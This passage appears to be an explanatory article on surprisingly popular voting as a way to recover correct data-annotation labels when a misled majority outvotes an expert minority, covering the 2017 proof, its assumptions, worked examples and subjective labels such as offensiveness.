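# Surprisingly popular voting: recovering correct labels when expert annotators are outnumbered

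## When most annotators are wrong, and how predicted vote shares can show it

Surprisingly popular voting combines many people's answers to a question into one. Each person answers the question and predicts how the others will answer. The method then selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, which may not be the answer with the most votes. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) introduced the method in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* and proved that, under stated assumptions, it finds the answer that the group's evidence best supports, even when most of the group is wrong.

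That property matters to anyone who pays people to label data. Annotators attach labels to texts, images or other items. They might label a comment as toxic, a skin lesion as malignant, or one sentence as following from another, and they often disagree.

### How a majority vote sets a label

Because single annotators make mistakes, many projects collect several labels for each item and combine them into one. The simplest method is a majority vote, which gives the item the label that most annotators chose. If no label has a majority, the project's managers can discard the item or ask one more annotator to break the tie.

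*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) surveyed papers that introduced text datasets at the main conferences in natural language processing (NLP). Among the papers that had to combine several labels into one, 34% reported a majority vote, 14% had someone choose the label by hand, and 1% used a statistical model of how reliable each annotator was. The largest group, 46%, did not state a method, so the true share of majority voting is probably well above a third.

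Developers use these labels to train AI systems, supply reward signals and evaluate the finished models, as Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. A model may therefore learn the mistake in a wrong label during training, and a better model may score lower in evaluation for not repeating it.

### Condorcet's jury theorem and its reverse

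The Marquis de Condorcet made a mathematical case for majority voting in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same chance of choosing the correct answer, and the voters' errors are independent. Condorcet showed in his jury theorem that if this chance is above one half, a larger group is more likely to have a correct majority, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

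Adding annotators makes a majority vote more accurate only if each annotator's chance of being right, *p*, is above one half. If two more join an odd number of annotators, they can change the outcome only when the existing majority leads by one vote. They overturn a correct majority if both are wrong, and a wrong majority if both are right. Repairing a wrong majority is therefore *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely as breaking a correct one. At *p* = 0.6, each added pair repairs three majorities for every two it breaks. At *p* = 0.4, it repairs two for every three it breaks.

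The effect is large with numbers of annotators that a project might actually hire:

| Annotators per item | Chance of a correct majority if each is right 60% of the time | Chance of a correct majority if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Prelec and colleagues found the pattern in the right-hand column among real people. They asked art professionals, mostly gallery managers, to estimate the market price of 20th-century artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel placed it there only 10% of the time. Expensive works are rare, and a person who does not recognise a piece can sensibly take that into account. But a majority vote counts this shared background knowledge once for every voter who relies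 on it.

Majority voting relies on annotators being more likely to be right than wrong on each item. Hiring annotators who are right more often than wrong on average doesn't ensure this, because the average can hide items they usually get wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) makes the general point that people may be right more often than wrong across a broad class of tasks and still be mostly wrong on the misleading ones.

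In a hypothetical dataset of 100 items, each annotator is right 85% of the time on 90 items and 35% of the time on the other 10, which are misleading. The annotators' average accuracy is 80%. A majority vote gets about 90.0% of the dataset right with five annotators per item and 90.6% with 25. Someone who looks only at overall accuracy will conclude that the extra labels helped a little, but they reduced the chance of a correct label on the misleading items from 24% to 6%.

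Annotators who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake because they read the same misleading text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence among the common causes that correlate voters' errors. One can recover independence by considering a single item at a time, with its evidence held fixed. But on misleading items, voters are then no longer more likely to be right than wrong, so it is hard to satisfy both assumptions of Condorcet's jury theorem at once.

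### The expert minority

Some annotators may still know the correct label for a misleading item. Prelec and colleagues asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most voted yes, presumably because they knew Philadelphia as a large and historic city in that state. Those who voted no probably also knew that the capital is Harrisburg. Annotators who have the evidence for the correct label but are outnumbered on an item form an expert minority. "Expert" here refers to knowledge about a particular item, not credentials, so the same annotator can belong to the expert minority on one item and to the misled majority on the next.

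Weighting votes by annotators' stated confidence corrects a wrong majority only if the people who are right are also a good deal more confident. On the Philadelphia question, the two groups were about equally confident, so the weighting left the wrong answer in place.

Even when the correct minority is more confident, the difference may be too small to change the result. In *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) give the example of Reno, Nevada, which is about 86 miles further west than Los Angeles, California. Most of Nevada lies east of most of California, so people tend to get this wrong. Suppose that 30% of respondents know that Reno is further west and 70% think it is not. On a five-point scale, the people who are right have an average confidence of 4.5 and the others 3.5. Out of every 100 respondents, the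 correct answer then gets 30 × 4.5 = 135 points and the wrong one 70 × 3.5 = 245. To win, the minority would need an average confidence above 8, which the five-point scale does not allow. Choosing better weights would not fully solve the problem, since Prelec and colleagues proved that no rule using only votes and confidences can be right in every case.

A confidence rating doesn't show why someone is confident. They may be sure of an answer because everybody "knows" it, or because they know a fact that few others do. In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec explained that the useful measure is how confident people are "that they have unique information".

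### The surprisingly popular rule

In surprisingly popular (SP) voting, each annotator votes for the label they think is correct and estimates the percentage of other annotators who will choose a given label (the predicted vote share). The SP rule is to choose the label whose actual vote share exceeds its average predicted vote share.

In the Reno example, the 30% who are right know that their knowledge is rare, and predict on average that 15% of the others will say "west". The 70% who are wrong expect nearly everyone to agree with them, and predict that only 10% will say "west". The average predicted vote share for "west" is therefore

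0.30 × 15% + 0.70 × 10% = 4.5% + 7% = 11.5%.

The actual share is 30%, far higher than people predicted, so the rule selects "west." "Not west" has a majority, with 70% of the votes, but people predicted it would get 88.5%. A case like this, where the SP rule selects a label other than the majority's, is called an overturn. The calculation doesn't require knowing who the experts are or whether they have been right before.

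The example works because people who know where Reno is can usually also see why others would get it wrong, so they predict the common mistake. People who make the mistake have no particular reason to expect disagreement. Both camps therefore predict few votes for "west", and it gets more votes than predicted. With the minority's predictions unchanged, the rule would pick the wrong answer only if the majority predicted that more than 36% of people disagree with them.

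The rule can also uphold the majority's answer. Prelec and colleagues also asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. Most people correctly said yes, and the share of "yes" votes exceeded the predicted share, so the rule kept that answer. In effect, the predictions replace the fixed 50% threshold with one that differs from question to question. For the artworks, the share of votes needed for a verdict of "expensive" fell from 50% to about 25%.

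Across 490 items in the 2017 studies, which covered state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the SP rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The rule also works on a single question, whereas statistical methods that estimate each annotator's reliability need the same people's answers to many questions before they can weight votes.

A precursor to this idea is the Bayesian truth serum, a payment rule that Prelec published in 2004. To encourage honest answers when nobody can check them, it pays people for accurate predictions and for giving answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. The 2017 paper used the same kind of comparison to identify the correct answer, since under the right assumptions an answer that is more common than predicted is correct.

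### Three conditions of real annotation work

The proof assumes an unlimited number of respondents who correctly infer from their evidence what other people will say. Real annotation projects differ in at least three ways that affect whether the result applies.

Many annotators work through online platforms for small sums, and a careful prediction takes effort that a flat fee does not reward. Suppose that half of the annotators on each side of the Reno question enter 50% without thinking. The average predicted share for "west" rises from 11.5% to 30.75%, just above the actual 30%, and the rule returns the wrong label. In early studies, the SP rule helped less with online workers. Compared with a majority vote, it cut errors by 14% in the one study that recruited from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and by 48% in the state-capital studies, whose participants came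 from MIT and Princeton. The questions also differed, so the workers may not be the reason for the gap.

Whether a comment is toxic depends at least partly on the reader, and *The Consensus Trap* (2026) treats toxicity and safety as matters on which no universal truth exists. If so, the SP rule is no better justified than a majority vote, because both Condorcet's theorem and the 2017 proof assume that a correct answer exists. Without one, a surprisingly popular label is an opinion that more people hold than others expect. That may be worth knowing, but it doesn't justify overruling the majority. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers and found that studies of subjective and social language used crowd workers more often than other studies did, so this problem tends to arise where the annotators are paid workers.

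The rule is appealing because nobody has to know who the experts are, but it works only if there are experts among the annotators. If a small group of misinformed annotators shares a wrong label that the majority does not expect, that label will also beat its predicted share. Published descriptions of annotators often give too little detail to tell which kind of minority is more likely. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that annotator training was reported for only 18.7% of tasks, and language proficiency for 24%.

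In forecasting studies by Rutchick and colleagues, the SP rule did best after a test had picked out the experts, a step the rule was supposed to make unnecessary. When 205 students forecast American football games, the SP rule picked the winner 51.4% of the time and a majority vote 53.9%. Among the students who had scored highest on a football quiz, the SP rule was ahead, with 60.2% against 59%. In forecasts of the 2018 US elections, the SP rule was right 80.0% of the time and the majority 79.1% for the full sample, compared with 82.7% and 79.6% for people who did well on a politics quiz. These differences are small, and forecasting a game is not the same as labelling an item whose answer someone already knows.

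## What the guarantee proves and what it assumes

In the Reno example, the surprisingly popular (SP) rule found the right answer because few people on either side expected others to vote "west". Prelec and colleagues proved that people's average prediction must underestimate the vote for the correct answer whenever they reason correctly from shared background knowledge and their own evidence. The short proof shows which features of an annotation project the result depends on.

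### A model with two possible worlds

The model contains one possible world for each answer to a question. If the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, then Philadelphia is the capital in the "yes" world and isn't in the "no" world. The "no" world is the actual one, but the people answering don't know that.

Before consulting their own memories, all respondents give the same probability to "yes" being the correct answer. This common prior represents what everybody knows, for example that Philadelphia is a large city. Each person also has a private piece of evidence, called a signal. In the simplest version there are two signals, one favouring each answer. Everyone knows how often people receive each signal when the correct answer is "yes" and when it is "no". Prelec and colleagues compare this to tossing one of two biased coins. Everyone knows how each coin is biased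 and sees the result of their own toss, but nobody knows which coin is in use.

Each person uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out the probability of "yes" from their signal, and votes "yes" if it is above a cutoff. With a cutoff of one half, people vote for the answer they think more likely. The theorem also allows other cutoffs, as long as everyone uses the same one. A lower cutoff could help with rare labels. If threats are so rare that no annotator ever thinks a comment more likely than not to contain one, a cutoff of one half makes everyone vote "no threat" and hides the differences in their evidence. Asking them to flag any comment with at least a 20% chance of being a threat could reveal those differences.

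Prelec and colleagues chose illustrative numbers for the Philadelphia example, with a common prior of 7/12 for "yes". In the "yes" world 20/21 of people vote "yes", and in the "no" world 2/3 do. "Yes" has a majority in both, so a majority vote doesn't show which world is the actual one.

Someone with a "yes" signal compares two ways of having received it:

- the "yes" world is actual and produced a "yes" signal: 7/12 × 20/21 = 5/9
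- the "no" world is actual and produced a "yes" signal: 5/12 × 2/3 = 5/18

Since 5/9 is twice 5/18, this person votes "yes" with a confidence of 2/3. For someone with a "no" signal, the two products are 7/12 × 1/21 = 1/36 and 5/12 × 1/3 = 5/36, so that person votes "no" with a confidence of 5/6.

To predict the share of "yes" votes, people take the share in each world and weight it by how likely they think that world is:

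- "yes" voters predict 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7
- "no" voters predict 1/6 × 20/21 + 5/6 × 2/3 = 5/7

In the actual world, 2/3 of people (67%) vote "yes", but the average predicted share for "yes" is 2/3 × 6/7 + 1/3 × 5/7 = 17/21, or about 81%. "No" gets 33% of the votes against a predicted 19%, so the SP rule correctly selects it.

If Philadelphia had been the capital, 95% of people would have voted "yes", more than the average prediction of 85%, so the rule would have selected "yes". McCoy (2018) states in *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd* that the same procedure gives the correct answer whichever world is the actual one.

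### Why votes and confidences are not enough

Prelec and colleagues built a model for the question of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, where the correct answer is "yes". They chose its numbers so that it produces exactly the same votes and confidences as the Philadelphia model.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | No | Yes |
| Common prior for "yes" | 7/12 | 1/3 |
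| "Yes" votes in the "yes" world | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| "Yes" votes in the "no" world | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Actual "yes" votes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of "yes" voters | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of "no" voters | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| "Yes" votes predicted by "yes" voters | 6/7 | 1/2 |
| "Yes" votes predicted by "no" voters | 5/7 | 1/4 |
| Average prediction of "yes" votes | 17/21 (81%) | 5/12 (42%) |

The two questions differ only in the predictions, so an analyst who collects only votes and confidences sees the same data for both. Any rule that uses only those data must give both questions the same answer, so it cannot get both right. Weighting votes by confidence gives "yes" for both and is wrong about Philadelphia, while choosing the answer whose supporters are most confident gives "no" for both and is wrong about Columbia.

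Theorem 1 of the 2017 paper shows that this problem is general. Whatever votes and confidences a crowd reports, for each possible answer there is some model that fits them and makes that answer correct. To build the model for a given answer, one divides each camp's share of the votes by the probability that the camp gives to that answer, then scales the results to add up to 1. The scaled results are how common each signal would have to be, averaged over the two worlds.

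Suppose the analyst wants "yes" to be correct. The "yes" camp gives (2/3) ÷ (2/3) = 1 and the "no" camp gives (1/3) ÷ (1/6) = 2, so the signals have frequencies of 1/3 and 2/3. Those frequencies and the confidences determine the rest of the model, giving the Columbia model. If the analyst wants "no" to be correct, the same steps give 2 and 2/5, or frequencies of 5/6 and 1/6, which lead to the Philadelphia model. The recipe works for any number of answers, provided that nobody has ruled one out completely. A larger crowd would not help, because the theorem already holds for an unlimited crowd with perfectly calculated confidences.

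The analyst does not know how people would have voted if the other answer had been correct. McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, point out that with this knowledge the problem would be easy, because the analyst could look for the answer that, if correct, would produce expected votes matching the actual ones. In the model, the voters know the expected votes for each possible correct answer, and each voter's prediction is a mixture of them.

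### Why the correct label beats its prediction

The guarantee is Theorem 2, which states that with two possible labels, people will on average underestimate the vote for the correct label unless everyone votes for it. Here *x* is the share of people who vote for the correct label in the actual world, and *y* is the share who would vote for it in the other world.

1. *The share x is larger than y.* Averaged over both worlds, people's probabilities for a label equal the common prior. Those who vote for the label are the people whose probability is above the cutoff, so as a group they give it a higher probability than the prior does. For Philadelphia, "no" voters give "no" a probability of 5/6, while the prior gives it 5/12. A vote for a label is therefore evidence that the label is correct. By Bayes' rule, this is possible only if such votes are more common in the world where it is correct.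 "No" gets 1/3 of the votes in the "no" world and 1/21 in the "yes" world.

2. *No prediction is above x.* Someone who gives the correct label a probability of *p* predicts that its vote share will be *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*. This equals *x* − (1 − *p*)(*x* − *y*), which is below *x* unless the person is certain of the correct label.

3. *The average prediction is below x.* None of the predictions is too high, and those of people who are less than certain are too low. The correct label therefore gets more votes than predicted. With only two labels the other one must get fewer, so the SP rule selects the correct label.

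With three or more labels, the correct label still gets a larger share of the votes than annotators predicted, but a wrong label may too, so this comparison is no longer enough to identify the correct one.

Averaging the expression in step 2 over the whole crowd also shows how large the surprise will be:

actual share − average predicted share = (*x* − *y*) × (average probability given to the wrong label).

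For Philadelphia, *x* − *y* is 1/3 − 1/21 = 6/21, and people give the wrong answer an average probability of 1/2. The share voting "no" therefore exceeds the predicted share by 6/21 × 1/2 = 3/21, or about 14 percentage points. If the evidence hardly differs between the worlds, the surprise is small even when most people are wrong.

The proof also shows that all the predictions err in the same direction. Schoenebeck and Tao (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, state this as a chain of inequalities. For "yes" votes on Philadelphia, the chain is

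14/21 < 15/21 < 18/21 < 20/21,

where the outer numbers are the vote shares in the "no" and "yes" worlds and the inner ones are the predictions of the "no" and "yes" voters. The actual share lands at one end, and every prediction lies on the same side of it. In the ideal case, then, a project would need many votes but only a single prediction, and that prediction could come from either camp. Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, found something similar for a procedure of their own, which asks people for probabilities instead of votes. It needs predictions from only as many people as there are possible answers.

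The proof therefore doesn't require averaging many predictions. Averaging is a precaution against human error, and it removes errors that differ from person to person but not an error that most annotators share.

Theorem 2 also makes a weaker assumption about voters than Condorcet's jury theorem, which requires each voter to be right more often than not. In Theorem 2, votes for a label need only be more common when that label is correct than when it isn't. McCoy and Prelec give an example in which answers A and B are equally likely beforehand, and a signal favouring A reaches 80% of people if A is correct and 70% if B is correct. If B is correct, 70% of people vote for A, so the majority is wrong. Applying Bayes' rule to these numbers shows that voters predict, on average, that A will get about 75% of the vote, so B is surprisingly popular by only about five points.

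### What the proof assumes

The simplest assumption is that the item has a correct label, the same for every annotator, and even this is doubtful for toxicity. Without this assumption, the shares *x* and *y* have no meaning, because they are defined by how people would vote if a given label were correct.

The proof also requires signals to be independent once the correct label is fixed. People may all be drawn towards the same wrong answer, as they are with Philadelphia, but each must receive their evidence separately. Suppose that, when "no" is correct, a misleading article reaches the crowd half the time. "Yes" gets 90% of the votes when the article circulates and about 43% when it doesn't, so the average is still two-thirds. Ideal respondents who know that such articles exist, but not whether this one circulated, will predict about 88% "yes" votes if they vote "yes" and 58% if they vote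 "no". When the article has circulated, the average prediction is therefore 85%, below the actual 90%, so the rule wrongly selects "yes". Recruiting more people from the same crowd would not correct the error.

Chen and colleagues show that their procedure still works if each person's evidence depends on that of a limited number of others, as long as it is nearly independent of everyone else's. They add that this assumption would be poor in politics if everyone relies on the same few news sources, but more natural for product reviews based on people's separate experiences. Annotators who all look up an unfamiliar phrase on the same website resemble the political case.

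*Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information* (Pan, Chen and Kong, 2023) studies the case of two experts who each recommend one of two actions and predict the other's recommendation. It measures each method by its worst-case regret, the largest amount by which its chance of being right can fall short of that of an observer who sees both experts' signals and knows how they relate to the truth. If the signals can be correlated in any way, no method can guarantee a regret below 0.5. Always following the first expert achieves 0.5, so using the predictions cannot improve the guarantee.

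If the signals are independent given the truth, predictions lower the best possible regret from 0.5 to 1/3 among methods that never choose at random. The method that achieves this follows whichever expert better predicted the other's recommendation. But tossing a coin whenever the experts disagree guarantees regret of at most 0.25 without predictions, and Pan and colleagues proved that adding predictions cannot improve on this. Independence alone therefore does not make predictions valuable. The 2017 guarantee also relies on a large crowd.

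Probably the most demanding assumption is that everyone knows the same model. People must share a prior and know how the votes would split in both worlds, including the one they believe is false. McCoy illustrates how this can fail with a secret sect whose leader has told its members that the world will end tomorrow. In a survey, "the world will end tomorrow" would get more votes than outsiders expect. The proof does not cover this case because either outsiders don't know how common the sect's "signal" is or the sect starts from a different prior. An annotation project could have the same problem with any misinformed minority.

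The guarantee can hold even when people's predictions of the vote are somewhat wrong. In the Philadelphia model, everyone could predict a "yes" vote 14 points lower than Bayes' rule implies, and the rule would still select "no". Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for their procedure, which tolerates predictions that are biased on average if the biases are small compared with the difference between the worlds. Annotators therefore need to predict one another's votes more accurately when the evidence does less to distinguish two labels.

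The guarantee also assumes that annotators are honest. An annotator who wants a particular label to win can vote for it and predict that hardly anyone else will. In the Reno example, suppose 70 of 100 people vote "not west", and 21 of those 70 predict that 100% of the others will say "west". This raises the average prediction for "west" from 11.5% to 30.4%, just above its actual vote share of 30%, so "not west" wins. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with the Bayesian truth serum. Schoenebeck and Tao, who study voters with a stake in the outcome, replace the average prediction with the median. If everyone else in the example gives their own camp's average, the median prediction for "west" is 15% despite the 21 manipulators, and "west" still wins.

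Finally, the theorem assumes an unlimited crowd, so that the actual vote share equals the expected one. In a small crowd, the two can differ by chance. In McCoy and Prelec's example, where B is surprisingly popular by five points, the rule would pick B about 72% of the time when B is correct and there are 30 ideal respondents.

### The best answer is not always the true one

Even when all these assumptions hold, Prelec and colleagues claim only that the rule gives the best answer given the evidence available to the crowd. If that evidence is incomplete or misleading, the answer that fits it best may be false. They therefore suggest replacing a question like "Will global temperature increase by more than 5%?" with one about whether such an increase is more likely than not, given current evidence.

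The same applies to labels. Suppose that dermatologists examine a photograph of a malignant skin lesion, but only a biopsy would reveal the malignancy. None of them has evidence for the correct label, so there is no expert minority for the rule to find. At best, the rule can recover whether the lesion is more likely to be malignant or benign given the photograph, so a project that needs the biopsy result will have to use biopsies.

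When an SP label disagrees with a known answer, the crowd may have predicted its own votes badly, or it may never have had the relevant evidence. Better predictions could fix only the first problem.

### Which prediction errors the rule tolerates

Real people don't calculate their predictions by Bayes' rule, but the proof only requires the average prediction to fall between the vote shares in the two worlds. For "yes" votes on Philadelphia, that means anywhere between 67% and 95%.

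Prelec and colleagues mention people who consider only the world they think more likely. Among these people, "yes" voters would predict 95% and "no" voters 67%, for an average of 86%. McCoy also considers people who ignore their own signal and weight the two worlds by the common prior. They would all predict 83%. Both averages are higher than the ideal 81%, so "no" would win by a slightly larger margin.

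People's tendency to expect others to agree with them, which psychologists call the false consensus effect, is also harmless. McCoy and Prelec describe a study in which students said whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent". Those who agreed predicted that 61% of other students would too, while those who refused predicted 30%. Such a difference can be rational, because a person's own choice is some evidence about what others will choose. In the Philadelphia model, where voters are perfectly rational, those who vote "yes" expect more "yes" votes than those who vote "no" do.

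The opposite tendency, giving one's own answer too little weight, is tolerable for the same reason that ignoring one's signal is. McCoy tested for it by checking whether people's own answers contained information about the crowd's votes that their predictions had missed, and found that this was true of 50% to 75% of respondents, depending on the study.

Predictions of 50% are more dangerous. Prelec and colleagues expect that people who find the task too hard will answer 50% or guess at random. They say this would move the result towards the majority's answer without reversing the rule's "correct directional influence". But enough such answers left the wrong label in place in the Reno example, and in the Philadelphia model the rule fails once more than 46% of people on each side predict 50%.

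McCoy warns that the SP answer could also be wrong if the correct voters are an expert minority who believe that most people share their knowledge, a bias called the curse of knowledge. How strong the bias would have to be to cause a failure depends on the size of the minority and on what the majority predicts.

### The break-even condition

That limit can be worked out without assuming anything about how people reason. Suppose that a share *f* of annotators vote for the correct label. On average, they predict that a share *a* of others will vote for it, and the annotators who vote for the wrong label predict a share *b*. The average predicted vote share for the correct label is then *fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*. The SP rule selects the correct label if

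*f* > *fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*.

Moving *fa* to the left gives *f*(1 − *a*) > (1 − *f*)*b*, or

*f*/(1 − *f*) > *b*/(1 − *a*).

On the right, *b* is the disagreement that the wrong voters expect, and 1 − *a* is the disagreement that the correct voters expect. The rule multiplies the size of each camp by the disagreement it expects and selects the label with the larger product. In the Reno example, "west" scores 30 × 85 = 2,550 and "not west" scores 70 × 10 = 700.

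With *a* = 15% and *b* = 10%, the right-hand side is 0.10/0.85, or about 0.118, so the correct voters win if they make up more than about 10.5% of the crowd. The condition also shows how strong the curse of knowledge must be to make the rule fail. If 30% of people know that Reno is further west and the majority's predictions stay the same, the rule fails only when those 30% expect more than about 77% of others to agree with them. This threshold is high because the majority is so sure that others agree with it.

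Real predictions are often less favourable. Prelec and colleagues reported the average predictions of each camp in their studies, and the break-even condition turns these into the share of votes that a label would need in order to win:

| Study | Label | Share predicted by those who voted for it | Share predicted by those who voted against it | Votes needed to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | False | 51% | 27% | 36% |
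| General knowledge (Mechanical Turk) | False | 55% | 41% | 48% |
| Skin lesions (dermatologists) | Malignant | 79% | 34% | 62% |
| Art prices (MIT students) | Above $30,000 | 46% | 22% | 29% |
| Art prices (art professionals) | Above $30,000 | 53% | 14% | 23% |

These predictions are averages over all items in a study, so the threshold for a single item could be quite different. Still, the figures for the art studies are close to the threshold of about 25% that Prelec and colleagues reported for artworks.

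The Mechanical Turk figure helps explain why the rule improved so little on a majority vote in that study. With a threshold of 48%, the two methods would disagree only on items where the vote was nearly tied. The workers' average predictions were between 40% and 60% for 81% of items, compared with 22% of items in the other studies. The workers may have been guessing, or they may have sensibly expected a close vote, since the researchers had chosen as many questions that most people got wrong as questions that most got right.

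In the skin lesion study, the dermatologists' predictions raised the threshold for "malignant" above one half. If 55% of dermatologists voted "malignant" and the group's predictions were average for the study, the rule would overturn the majority and select "benign". This would be an improvement if dermatologists call too many lesions malignant, but otherwise it would be a dangerous mistake. We cannot tell which from the break-even condition, because the arithmetic is the same in both cases.

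## Deciding whether a subjective label has a correct answer to recover

A biopsy can show whether the surprisingly popular (SP) rule was right to overturn a majority of dermatologists, but no laboratory test can show whether a comment is offensive. However, people call several sorts of question "subjective", and some of them have a correct answer.

Annotators often disagree about such labels. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites agreement of 27% for GoEmotions, a dataset of emotions in text, and 46% for HateXplain, a dataset of hate speech, on a scale where 0% is chance agreement and 100% is perfect agreement. Low agreement doesn't prove that there is no correct label, since people also disagreed about whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, a question that has a correct answer.

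### Three questions behind the word "offensive"

Suppose a project asks annotators to mark comments as offensive. Its managers might want to know any of three things:

- *A guideline judgement:* does the comment break the platform's written guidelines?
- *A population fact:* what share of readers would the comment offend?
- *A personal reaction:* does the comment offend you?

A guideline judgement has a correct answer wherever the guidelines settle the case. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) mentions that Facebook moderators used guidelines 300 pages long. An annotator who remembers an exception in a document of that length knows something that most others have missed, and probably realises that they have, so the SP rule is promising here. Where the guidelines have gaps, annotators can use only their own judgement,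 and there is no correct label to recover until somebody extends the guidelines.

Röttger and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa, in the last column, measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
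|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Annotators given the short definition disagreed about as much as those asked for their personal feelings, and there was no systematic difference in which posts divided the two groups. A project that supplies a one-sentence definition is therefore probably collecting personal reactions, however it words its question. Detailed guidelines define a correct answer, but they also leave few posts with a large minority, so the SP rule has fewer labels to correct. The rule could still help where most annotators misread the same clause of the guidelines.

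A population fact also has a true answer, but that answer is a percentage, not one of the labels on the form. When a label records a personal reaction, each annotator can answer truthfully, and there is no reason to expect them all to agree. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) told annotators in its instructions that no text had a single correct rating and that the project would average their ratings.

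A small change of wording can change what kind of question annotators are answering. "Which emotion does this post express?" might refer to the reader's own impression, what most readers would see, or what the writer felt. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared annotators' labels with emotions the writers had reported, so annotators could be wrong. Wording also affects the votes. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that annotators label the same objects differently when they answer a factual question than when they judge whether an object violates a rule based on those facts.

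### What the SP verdict means when 40% say "offensive"

Suppose 40% of annotators call a comment offensive and the average predicted vote share for "offensive" is 30%. The SP rule selects "offensive" and overturns the 60% majority. The possible worlds in the proof are the possible answers to the question, so what this result means depends on what the project asked.

Suppose the label is a guideline judgement, and the comment is equally likely beforehand to break the guidelines or not. 40% of annotators report a violation when there is one, and 20% do when there isn't. If the comment does break the guidelines, then by Bayes' rule annotators will predict, on average, that 30.5% of them will report a violation. These figures are very close to those in the example. Since 40% actually report one, more than predicted, the SP verdict is that the comment breaks the guidelines, which is correct even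 though the other 60% missed the violation.

The label can be read as a fact about a population of readers. If the annotators are a random sample of those readers, their vote share is the best estimate of the share the comment would offend, here 40%, whatever anyone predicted. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 annotators and about 43 with five. If the managers want to know whether the comment would offend most readers, the best answer is no, so the majority label is right and the SP label is wrong.

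We can still fit the theorem to this case by supposing that the comment offends either 40% of readers or 20%. The calculation is the same as before, and SP correctly selects the world with 40%, but the vote count had already shown this.

If the label records a personal reaction, neither the 40% of annotators who took offence at the comment nor the 60% who did not are mistaken about it. The 10-point gap shows only that annotators underestimated how many of the others would take offence.

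The votes and predictions are identical in all three cases, so nobody can tell from the data which question the annotators were answering.

### Pluralistic ignorance

Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when people misjudge what others privately think. *The Illusion of Disapproval*, which examines attitudes to tattooed teachers, explains that measuring it means comparing people's private views with the views they attribute to others. The SP rule makes the same comparison, so when people misjudge a shared preference, it will pick a winner even though there is no correct answer.

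Andre, Boneva and colleagues interviewed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries for *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* and found that 69% were willing to give 1% of their income to fight climate change. On average, the same people predicted that only 43% of people in their country would be willing, according to thinc.blog's *Support for Climate Action is International, Broad and Deep* (2024), and the prediction was too low in every country.

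"Willing" is thus surprisingly popular by 26 points, and the majority also chose it. If only 45% had been willing and the predictions had stayed the same, the SP rule would still select "willing", but it would make no sense to tell the other 55% that they were mistaken about their own willingness.

The rule can also fail on a question of fact when people misjudge what others believe. In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) asked 3,653 people in 11 countries to estimate their compatriots' beliefs about climate change, and compared the estimates with an earlier opinion survey. In Brazil, 55% of people believed that human activity was mainly responsible, and respondents underestimated this share by 12.3 points. In China, the share was 23%, and respondents overestimated it by 17.3 points. The average predictions were therefore similar,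 at about 43% in Brazil and 40% in China.

When the answers are grouped into "mainly human-caused" and everything else, the SP rule accepts "mainly human-caused" in Brazil and rejects it in China, although the cause of climate change is the same in both countries. The two publics may have different evidence that supports different answers, but the theorem also requires people to know how opinion would divide in each possible world, and errors this large make that hard to believe.

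Geiger and colleagues note that people generally overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones. In all 11 countries, for example, respondents overestimated the share of people who deny the climate is changing, by 6 to 11 points. This tendency favours the majority's label, because common labels get more votes than predicted and rare ones get fewer. They also suggest that outspoken minorities can make their views seem more widespread than they are. An annotation project could have the reverse problem if people who dislike a certain kind of joke usually keep quiet about it. Others will then underestimate their number, and "offensive" may be surprisingly popular for that reason alone.

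In *Illusory interparty disagreement*, Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024) described hateful posts to 3,357 Americans and asked whether they would remove them, and whether a typical Republican or Democrat would. Participants said they would remove the posts in most cases, from 54.6% for posts targeting White people to 60.4% for those targeting Black people. Democrats underestimated how often Republicans would remove posts targeting Black people and overestimated how often they would remove posts targeting White people. Comparing Republicans' votes with Democrats' predictions would make "remove" surprisingly popular for posts targeting Black people and "keep" surprisingly popular for posts targeting White people, in both cases because Democrats misjudged Republicans.

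### Labels that combine a fact with a preference

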